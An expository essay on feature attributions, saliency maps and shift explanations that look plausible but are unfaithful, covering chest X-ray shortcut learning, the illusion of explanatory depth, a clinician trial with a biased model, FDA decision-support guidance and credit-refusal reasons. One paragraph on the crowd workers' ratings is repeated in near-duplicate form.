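# Plausible but wrong explanations of models and data shifts, and the harm when policy relies on them

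## What it means for an explanation to be plausible but wrong

Machine-learning models read X-rays, score loan applications and answer questions, but few of the people who rely on them can follow the calculation behind an output. So the models come with explanations, such as a coloured picture, a list of reasons or a paragraph of prose. Statisticians and officials also offer explanations when two datasets differ, for instance when one region's death rate is higher than another's. In both settings, an explanation is a statement, picture or score that someone offers as the reason for the output or the difference. People use explanations to decide whether to trust a model, what to repair when the data change, and which rule to adopt. An explanation can be plausible because it fits everything its readers expect and still be false, which leaves those decisions without a sound basis.

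### A pneumonia model and a metal token

Technicians taking a chest X-ray often place a small metal token in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different tokens. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied how such details can affect a model. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and tested them on new X-rays from both places and from a hospital network in Indiana.

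The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so the hospital a film came from strongly predicts its label. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every film with pneumonia ranks above every film without it. Sorting the films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on films from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new films from those hospitals, but 0.815 on films from Indiana.

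Suppose a more extreme model's output depends only on the token. Its vendor supplies a heat map with every prediction, and the map highlights the lower left lung. A heat map is the image version of a feature attribution, a method that gives each of a model's inputs a share of the credit for an output. Its colour marks the regions that supposedly mattered. Radiologists look for pneumonia in the lungs, so they would find this explanation plausible, meaning convincing whether or not it is true. But it is not faithful, because a faithful explanation identifies what actually determined the output, which here is the token. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper on the explanations that language models give of themselves, also distinguishes how convincing an explanation looks from how accurately it reflects the decision process.

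The two properties vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The output depends on the lungs; the heat map glows over the lungs | The output depends on the token; the heat map glows over the lungs |
| **Implausible** | The output depends on the token; the heat map glows over the token | The output depends on the token; the heat map glows over a shoulder |

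A heat map that highlights the shoulder does little harm because nobody believes it. A heat map that highlights the token is correct and gives the hospital the warning it needs, but a radiologist could reasonably mistake it for a fault in the explanation software and ignore it. Anyone who chooses explanation methods by asking doctors which heat maps look right will tend to reject the accurate heat map of a bad model and keep the false one.

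Plausibility also depends on the reader, whereas faithfulness does not. A technician who knows that hospitals use different tokens would find the highlighted token believable as an explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of medical text, where technical vocabulary may persuade a lay reader but a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. Neither plausibility nor faithfulness shows that the prediction was right. A model can miss a case of pneumonia even when the explanation accurately describes how it reached its prediction.

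### Three ways to be wrong

The heat map over the lungs is a false explanation of the model, which is the simplest kind of error. The only way to correct it is to test the model itself, for example by covering the token and seeing whether the output changes.

An explanation can also be true of the model but false about the world. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Many films labelled "pneumothorax" in the NIH collection therefore show a tube, and a network could learn to detect the tube. A heat map highlighting the tube would then be faithful to the model. But a reader who inferred from it that a patient without a tube probably has no collapsed lung would be badly wrong in an emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has treated them. Testing the explanation against the model would not reveal this error,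 because the two agree. To notice it, the reader has to know that many of the films were taken after treatment.

Other explanations are true, but people read more into them than they show. In the token study, Zech and colleagues published heat maps that highlight the metal token. The maps come from a separate network that the researchers trained to name the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH films. They show that the token reveals the hospital. They don't directly show how the pneumonia network reached its outputs, although it is easy to take them as proof that it relied on the token.

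Zech and colleagues provided better evidence on that question with an experiment. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the resulting network scored 0.739 on the two home hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the home score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. So the networks did use the hospital to predict pneumonia when it was informative. The experiment does not show that they identified the hospital by the token. In a sample of 100 NIH films, nearly three quarters of the image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cutting the tokens out of the films would probably not have fixed the problem.

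### When the explanation is about data

The Indiana films also illustrate distribution shift, a difference between the data one has (the source) and the data one now faces or compares it with (the target). Here the source is the combined films from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and the target is the films from Indiana. A shift explanation is an account of what changed between the two. It may involve no model, in which case faithfulness to a model doesn't apply and the only question is whether the explanation is true of the data.

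The network's AUC fell from 0.931 on pooled films from Mount Sinai and NIH to 0.815 on films from Indiana. Zech and colleagues think the pooled score was likely higher because the network could adjust its outputs to each hospital's pneumonia rate, which gives no advantage within a single hospital. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone, although it had learned from those hospitals' machines. An engineer could naturally attribute the fall at Indiana to machines that produce different-looking pictures, and work on image processing. If Zech and colleagues are right, that work would recover little of the fall, because 0.931 never measured how well the network detects pneumonia in a patient.

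The difference in pneumonia rates also has two possible explanations. One is that Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, since most of its films were portable scans of inpatients whom doctors considered too unstable to move, while all the Indiana films came from outpatients. The other is that part of the difference came from labelling. Software labelled a Mount Sinai film as positive whenever the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites applied. Zech and colleagues believe that either factor could produce a large gap, but their data do not show how much each contributed. A health official who heard only about the sicker patients would have no particular reason to ask about the labels.

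### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists have reason to doubt that readers notice when an explanation has left them with less understanding than they think, though noticing could help them protect themselves. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to believe they understand how something works better than they do. The illusion becomes apparent when they try to explain it in detail.

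*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on memory and the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including zippers and can openers. Then they wrote out the mechanism of four of the items as a step-by-step causal chain. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

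People's ratings of their own understanding fell. In an interview with Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman puts the initial average at around the middle of the scale. So people had claimed only a reasonable understanding, and mostly could not demonstrate it.

In a more recent experiment, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023, *Broad effects of shallow understanding*) had 240 people online rate six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. This experiment left out the training in how to use the scale. Ratings of the explained device showed a dependable but fairly modest drop, with a t statistic of −4.62, which works out to about 0.3 of a standard deviation of the individual changes.

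Meyers and colleagues also found that trying to explain one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood things they had not tried to explain. After struggling to explain a zipper, participants were less sure that they knew how snow forms. This complicates the usual account, in which writing out how a zipper works exposes the gaps in what one knows about zippers. Perhaps the attempt produces a general feeling of ignorance. People also tend to give higher answers the first time they rate something, so their ratings might fall even if they explained nothing. To account for this, Meyers and colleagues added a group that explained nothing to their second and third experiments, and still found that explaining one thing lowered the ratings of others.

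The illusion is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults judge their own knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms. People who do not know the capital of a country are usually aware that they do not know it. It is harder to say what a complete explanation of a mechanism would contain, and people can mistake familiarity with its parts, or with operating it, for knowledge of how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A predictive model is a mechanism in this sense, and most of its users have learned to operate it.

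### Lay readers of attribution scores

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read feature attributions. They asked participants to imagine they were private lenders on a crowd-lending website. Each participant saw a table of 16 loan requests, with a model's predicted risk of default beside each one. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees, and it used seven facts about the applicant and the loan.

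The explanations were Shapley values, a widely used form of feature attribution based on a game-theory rule for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Every prediction starts from a base of 32%, the share of loans in the data that defaulted. Each fact about the applicant raises or lowers that figure, and the base plus all these changes equals the prediction. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the prediction by 7 percentage points. The table showed increases in red and decreases in blue, with stronger colour for larger effects. Participants could call up new sets of requests and invent an applicant to see what the model would predict.

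Forty people recruited through a university mailing list did the study on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers did it alone. All of them rated their understanding on a seven-point scale after exploring the table for up to ten minutes, again after writing 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved in general, again after answering eight questions about what the model would predict for new applicants, and a last time after seeing their answers beside the model's. The crowd workers started with an extra stage in which they saw predictions without any explanation.

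| Average self-rating (1 to 7) | With a moderator (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | no such stage | 4.33 |
| After exploring the scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The average rating fell from its peak by 0.87 of a point in the moderated group and by 1.11 points among the crowd workers. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers were at least one level lower than they had been after exploring the scores. On the scale that Chromik and colleagues used, a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the model's inputs. Both groups' averages fell from a little above that level to a little below it.

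Their answers suggest that the lower ratings were more accurate. The moderated participants got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from blind guessing, so both groups had learned something, but not much. The crowd workers spent less than half as long on the table as the moderated group (3.8 minutes against 9.8), made larger errors, and were more confident in their answers.

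Ratings fell at different points in the two groups, which matters for any proposal to have users test their own understanding. Participants with a moderator present lowered their ratings after just writing an explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had. The crowd workers hardly changed theirs after writing explanations and answering most of eight questions wrongly, and lowered them only after seeing their scores. Chromik and colleagues attribute this to effort, arguing that self-explanation corrects people who are willing to think hard. The study had no group that re-rated without an examination, so the worry about second ratings applies to it. I doubt that matters much for the crowd workers, since their first two re-ratings barely moved the average and the third, after they saw their results, lowered it by a full point.

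The worry has little basis for the crowd workers, though, because their average barely changed in two consecutive re-ratings, then fell by a full point in the third, which came after the results.

It is less clear how much of the overrating came from the explanations. The crowd workers already rated themselves at 4.33 after seeing only predictions, and the Shapley values added 0.42, so most of the misplaced confidence preceded the explanations. The study did not test a group that had seen only predictions, so it cannot separate the effect of the Shapley values from the confidence people already had. It also covered only educated lay people and one simple table of loans, and Chromik and colleagues caution that risk managers or physicians may reason differently.

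Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked, and their remarks show how they misunderstood the explanations. One decided that credit history moved the prediction whatever the applicant's other details, until a new set of requests included an exception. Some built rules from two facts, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that a third, such as gender, also affected the prediction. Others saw that having two dependants had some effect, assumed the effect must grow or shrink steadily with the number of dependants, and called the model illogical when it did not. The scores add up to the model's prediction by construction, but participants turned true statements about one applicant into rules about all applicants.

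### From explanation to consequence

A wrong explanation does harm when someone believes it, bases a decision on that belief, and the decision hurts the people who live with it. Any of these steps can fail to happen. Nobody acts on a heat map they find absurd, a mistaken belief about a zipper rarely harms anyone, and a decision made for the wrong reason can still turn out well. To trace harm to an explanation, one therefore has to show that people believed it and that the decision would have been different without it.

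Suppose that a hospital in Indiana is considering the network trained on films from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and that it comes with the imaginary heat map over the lungs. The managers conclude from the map that the network detects disease in lung tissue. Because lungs are much the same everywhere, they buy it without testing it on their own films. Zech and colleagues' results suggest that the hospital would get many false alarms. When set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged about 29% of the pneumonia-free films from its home hospitals and 77% of those from Indiana. Of the Indiana films it flagged, 1.3% showed pneumonia, compared with 1.0% of all the Indiana films. The Indiana estimates are rough because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there.

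## Heat maps on chest X-rays and the doctors who read them

The heat map over the lungs in the Indiana example was imaginary. Real heat maps are calculated, but with some popular methods the result barely depends on what the model has learned. Other methods respond to the model, and researchers have used them to find serious faults. But clinicians still have to recognise the fault in the heat map and give the model's advice less weight, and a trial with 457 clinicians suggests that they mostly do not.

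### How a gradient heat map is made

A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using weights that it acquired in training, and ends with a score for each possible answer, such as "pneumonia". To make the simplest kind of heat map, software takes one of these scores and works out, for every pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient. If $x$ is the image and $S(x)$ the score, the map is

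$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The software computes the gradients for all the pixels in a single backward pass through the network, from the score to the image. It then usually drops the plus and minus signs, rescales the values and overlays them on the X-ray as colours.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the model's score is $3x_1 - x_2$. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so the first appears three times as bright on the heat map. These gradients are the model's weights, so changing the weights changes the map, as one would want from an explanation of the model.

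Gradients have drawbacks in larger networks. They describe only tiny changes, so a pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero because the score has levelled off. Raw gradient maps also tend to look like scattered speckle. Researchers have developed several variants to deal with these problems:

- *Gradient × input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness.
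- *Integrated Gradients* starts from a blank image, moves in small steps towards the real one, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.
- *SmoothGrad* averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- *Guided Backpropagation* alters the backward pass by discarding negative values as it goes.
- *Grad-CAM* stops at the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids showing where the network has detected various patterns. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a soft blob of colour.
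- *Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail.

According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), visual appeal often guided the development of methods for making heat maps, also called saliency maps. The paper introduces a test that does not depend on how good the picture looks.

### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

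The test starts with a trained network and its heat map for an image. The researchers replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and draw the map again. They do the same to each earlier layer in turn, until nothing the network learned remains. A map that shows what the network learned should look very different by then.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a widely used network for recognising objects in photographs, and scrambled it in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits and clothing. They compared the maps by eye and with several numerical measures of similarity, including whether the same pixels still ranked highest.

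| Method | The map as the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed substantially |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Still showed the outline of the object, but with scrambled signs |

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produce nearly the same picture whether a model is excellent, faulty or random, so they are little help in finding out what is wrong with it.

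The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the map keeps the signs of its values, which are positive where a pixel raises the score and negative where it lowers it. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the similarity to the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers. When they dropped the signs, the map for a photograph of a bird still showed a recognisable bird after they had scrambled many layers. The signed values did depend on the model, but a reader could not have seen this from a map without signs.

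In a second test, the researchers trained the same network design on data with shuffled labels. The network memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than guessing on new ones. Its gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Its Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers give the medical example that if a map stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

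### Why the failed maps look convincing

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a model or any training. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several heat maps and found them strikingly similar, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and related methods.

A picture of the edges in a photograph of a bird will show the bird. A viewer who already knows that the right answer is "bird" sees the bird highlighted and concludes that the network relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias. If viewers judge a map by whether it shows the correct object, an edge detector will pass on almost any photograph with a clear subject.

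Simple arithmetic explains part of the resemblance in two ways. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, so a black pixel, with brightness zero, always scores zero. A white digit on a black background therefore keeps its outline however random the weights are. The second explanation applies to networks that slide a small filter across the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one such filter, three pixels by three. At each position, the filter either switches a unit on or leaves it off, and a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the units around it are on. Across an even patch of the image, that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter is untrained. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they have not proved it.

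The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes Guided Backpropagation as close to an edge detector and says that the method looked ground-breaking when it came out.

The strong edges on a chest film are the ribs, the outline of the heart and the diaphragm. A failing method may trace these structures, but this is a guess because Adebayo and colleagues did not test X-rays. If it did, the map would look anatomical and a radiologist would probably find it reasonable. The map would also look much the same whether the model detected disease in the lungs or relied on the metal token, and that is the difference a hospital most needs to know about.

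### How much the check proves

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test may be unfair to the methods that failed, because the outcome depends on the task. If every photograph contains one object on a plain background, maps of a trained network and a random one may both cover that object, because there is nothing else to cover. The paper therefore uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Only one object determines each network's label, so the correct map is partly known in advance. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed this version of the test. The ordinary gradient also passed.

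This weakens the case for banning Guided Backpropagation outright, and it is relevant to chest X-rays because the lungs and the token are also separate objects. But a doctor who receives a heat map does not know whether the X-ray and the model resemble the task where the method worked or the one where it failed. The original result still shows that a map highlighting the expected object is poor evidence about the model.

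Passing the check shows only that the map depends on the model's weights, and such a map can still give most of the colour to the wrong pixels. The check can rule out a method for some purposes, and researchers still use it that way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a new type of image classifier with built-in heat maps. It scrambles the classifier's weights layer by layer and takes the low similarity of the resulting maps as a sign that they show what the classifier really uses, but the low similarity supports only the conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

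### COVID-19 detectors and the letters in the corner

Heat maps have also revealed faults that accuracy figures did not show. In 2020 researchers built thousands of models to identify COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Many reported high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of network described in several papers on these models, trained it on similar data and examined what it had learned.

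The positive films came from a public collection of 408 radiographs compiled from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The negative films came from a collection of 112,120 taken at the NIH Clinical Center. Because no source supplied both kinds, any systematic difference between the two collections, such as lettering style or how patients stood, predicted the disease perfectly.

The network did very well on new films from the same two collections, but it lost half its predictive performance on films from hospitals in the region of Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler models showed the same gap, so the network's complexity did not explain it. Another possible reason was that the published films showed unusually obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients whose lungs looked normal.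 But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They also trained networks on the Spanish films alone, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from one region and one research team had published both sets. These networks also did well on films from the same source and poorly on films from elsewhere. The negative films came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, at different dates, so the two sets may still have differed enough for the networks to learn shortcuts.

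To see what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues drew heat maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that compares each film with many reference films instead of a single blank image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side and arrows drawn on the published figures. On one positive film the brightest regions were the bottom corners, and on another the only highlighted region was the diaphragm.

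Integrated Gradients can produce a sensible-looking picture from a random network, so these maps alone would not have shown whether the network relied on the side markers. The researchers then swapped the markers between one positive and one negative film and ran both through the network again. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive film and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's odds as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative film's odds more.

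The maps had also highlighted the shoulders, which tend to sit higher in the positive films. Moving the shoulders of a negative film up to the top corners multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700. These experiments provide direct evidence, unlike the heat maps in the token study by Zech and colleagues, because DeGrave and colleagues changed the marker and observed how the disease detector responded. The figures come from individual films, so they show that the network used the markers, but not how much it did so on average.

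Testing at other hospitals would have missed some shortcuts, which strengthens the case for heat maps. Networks could tell a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, from films at new hospitals almost as well as at the old ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a network can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. A hospital that tries a model on its own films, as the Indiana managers should have done, could still buy one that relies on such a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use.

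That conclusion goes further than their evidence. Experts in the method, who were deliberately searching for faults, used the maps to decide where to look, then confirmed what they found with edited films. Simplified accounts still lost some of the detail. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, wrote that the models ignored clinically significant indicators. But the paper attributes a minority of the performance to real signs of disease, and reports that a second type of network, trained to make negative films look positive, altered the lungs as well as the lettering.

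Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks designed to detect one kind of shortcut each. They detected differences in image sharpness and contrast between positive and negative films in COVIDx, an early open collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This result covers only those two shortcuts. A review one year into the pandemic had found a lack of clinically viable models, and in 2025 *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still named shortcut learning as a major reason. It adds that the problem extends beyond COVID-19 and that more data does not necessarily solve it. If the review was right, the false accuracy mostly wasted research effort, because few of the models were ready for patients.

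### Clinicians who saw the fault and followed the advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heat maps help hospital doctors avoid being misled by a bad model. They surveyed 457 clinicians in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. According to The Hospitalist, these were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who look after patients in hospital, so the trial was not about specialists in reading X-rays.

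Each participant reviewed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, test results and a chest X-ray. For each case, participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) each were to be the cause. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were right.

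Participants saw two of the cases without AI advice, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with heat maps that explained them (226 people).

At baseline, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy moved from there.

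| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about −9 |

The standard model made clinicians slightly more accurate, and adding heat maps helped a little more. The biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, much more than the standard model raised it. Adding heat maps to the biased model recovered about 2 of those points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Clinicians who had the biased model and its heat maps were right about 64% of the time, so they would have done better without AI.

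*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, published by the researchers' own university, the University of Michigan, reports that the heat maps explicitly highlighted irrelevant information. For patients over 80, for example, they highlighted low bone density, which does not tell a doctor whether someone has pneumonia. These maps were implausible but faithful, like the map that highlights the metal token, so they did not have the fault that Guided Backpropagation has. Most of the damage happened even though the maps showed that the model was using irrelevant information.

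The failure may not have been entirely in how the doctors read the heat maps. A heat map shows where a model is sensitive, but not why. Colour over a rib or the spine could mean that the model is judging the patient's age from the bones, or that an imprecise method has spread the colour from the lung beside it. Jabbour called for tools that explain to clinicians, in a way they can understand, why a model decides as it does.

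The trial's limits could skew its results in different directions. Participants could not examine a patient or ask a colleague about an odd result, which may have made them rely on the model more than they would at work. Half of the AI advice they saw came from a biased model, a much higher share than a hospital would knowingly accept. Each participant also saw only three cases with biased advice, and a doctor who used such a model for months might notice its pattern of errors.

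No group in the trial saw biased advice paired with a false map over the lungs, which would have been a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Clinicians seem unlikely to do better with such a map, because it would give them even less cause for doubt than the maps that exposed the reason for the bad advice, and they mostly followed the advice even then.

### What newer studies add

Older research often asked clinicians how they felt about explanations. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a 2024 review, covers seven studies of medical images, four of which linked explanations to higher trust. In one, 70% of the participating pathologists and neuropathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Higher trust is good only if the model is trustworthy, because a biased model does more harm when clinicians trust it more.

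Some trials measured accuracy but left out cases where the software was wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations helped clinicians judge sore throats more accurately, but the clinicians saw only correct advice. Anything that makes people agree with the software will raise accuracy under those conditions. The paper acknowledges this and recommends that later work include the software's errors.

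*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to November 2025. Of the 5,687 papers screened, 51 were studies in which health professionals had evaluated explanations of medical-image models. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. The predictions raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. Adding explanations raised it by another 0.8 points, a gain small enough that it could easily be noise with so few people.

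Across the 51 studies, feature attributions such as heat maps more often improved clinicians' opinions of the software, but their effect on decisions and on overreliance (accepting a system's output when it is wrong) was less clear. The results looked better for explanations that show similar past cases or refer to features doctors have names for. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. They found that only 12 of the studies appeared in journals mainly for practising clinicians, so clinicians who use heat maps are unlikely to come across the evidence about them.

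Their review is consistent with the 2023 trial but does not confirm it, because few studies deliberately give clinicians wrong advice with a faithful explanation. Language models can now also justify a diagnosis in ordinary prose. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in 2026, observes that research on physicians who use these models has mostly measured whether the diagnoses are correct and neglected how the explanations affect the physicians' decisions.

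### The legal condition that clinicians can review the basis

US law gives explanations a formal role in deciding which medical software needs oversight. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and therefore from the device rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. To qualify, software must meet four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out and interprets:

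1. Its purpose does not include analysing medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations.

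The first condition excludes every X-ray model discussed so far, so software that analyses a chest film remains a device however good its heat map is. The fourth condition matters for software that works from text and numbers. One of the FDA's examples is a program that takes a patient's age and sex and a radiologist's written findings of low bone density, and lists follow-up options for the doctor.

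The FDA issued the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. It is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth condition in other ways. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, what data its developers used, and how well it did in clinical studies. Doctors should be able to use this account to judge whether the data represent their own patients. The FDA also recommends that the software provide relevant facts about the individual patient, flag missing or unexpected inputs, and present the most useful information first to avoid overwhelming the reader.

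The guidance also discusses automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. The FDA holds that this bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user lacks time to consider anything else. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth condition, whatever explanation it provides. A program that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart problem may be exempt from device rules, but not if it predicts that risk for the next 24 hours. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the 2022 version placed urgency under the third condition, so the overall approach has changed little. The firm adds that the FDA still has not defined what counts as time-critical.

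The trial by Jabbour and colleagues bears on the reasoning behind this rule, although it does not test the rule directly. Its model analysed X-rays, which the first condition excludes, and its patients had acute respiratory failure, where decisions are often urgent. The fourth condition is based on the assumption that professionals who can review the basis for a recommendation will not depend on the recommendation. The FDA names lack of time as a reason they might. The clinicians in the trial were answering a survey with no patient waiting, and they saw heat maps of what the biased model was using, but their accuracy still fell by about 9 percentage points. Time may be necessary for an independent review, but the trial gives little reason to think that it is enough.

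The FDA is also asking for something other than heat maps, and the trial cannot show whether its recommendations would work better. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether pictures of individual cases protect clinicians, but not whether a description of the training data does. The COVID-19 detectors suggest that such a description might. An alert doctor would have learned more about the danger from one sentence stating that every positive film came from publications and websites, and every negative film from one American hospital, than from a heat map of any one patient. Another trial would have to test whether a busy doctor would read that sentence and discount the software's advice because of it.

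Developers could run such a trial themselves. Under the guidance, they may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth condition. At a town hall in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), someone asked what kind of evidence would be suitable. An FDA official replied that the agency had no specific recommendations but might ask for test results if it doubted that a product qualified. He also said that software built on a language model could meet the condition if it sufficiently enabled independent review.

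A usability test could easily miss this problem. Software that encourages misplaced trust will do well if the test asks doctors whether they found the explanation clear, or gives them only correct recommendations. A more informative test, which the FDA does not ask for in its guidance, would include some wrong recommendations, show the basis for them, and count how often doctors follow them.

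## The reasons lenders give for refusing credit

In consumer lending, US law requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant why. This explanation is for the person the decision affects, whereas the FDA's guidance is about explanations that help professionals decide whether to follow a recommendation. When a machine-learning model assessed the application, the lender needs a method for working out the reasons. Different methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, and so can different models that predict equally well.

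### What the letter has to contain

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which also forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, a lender must give its specific, principal reasons when it refuses an application, closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Telling applicants that they fell short of the lender's internal standards, or scored too low, is not enough.

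The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation B and publishes official interpretations of it. Under these interpretations, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to give a set number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

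The law therefore puts faithfulness above plausibility. A lender must disclose the actual reason for refusing credit, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The official interpretations give the age of a car as an example, which the CFPB quoted in a 2022 circular on complex algorithms (Federal Register, 2022). According to the circular, Congress wanted the duty to explain refusals to discourage lenders from discriminating and to let applicants improve their credit or correct wrong information that a lender had relied on.

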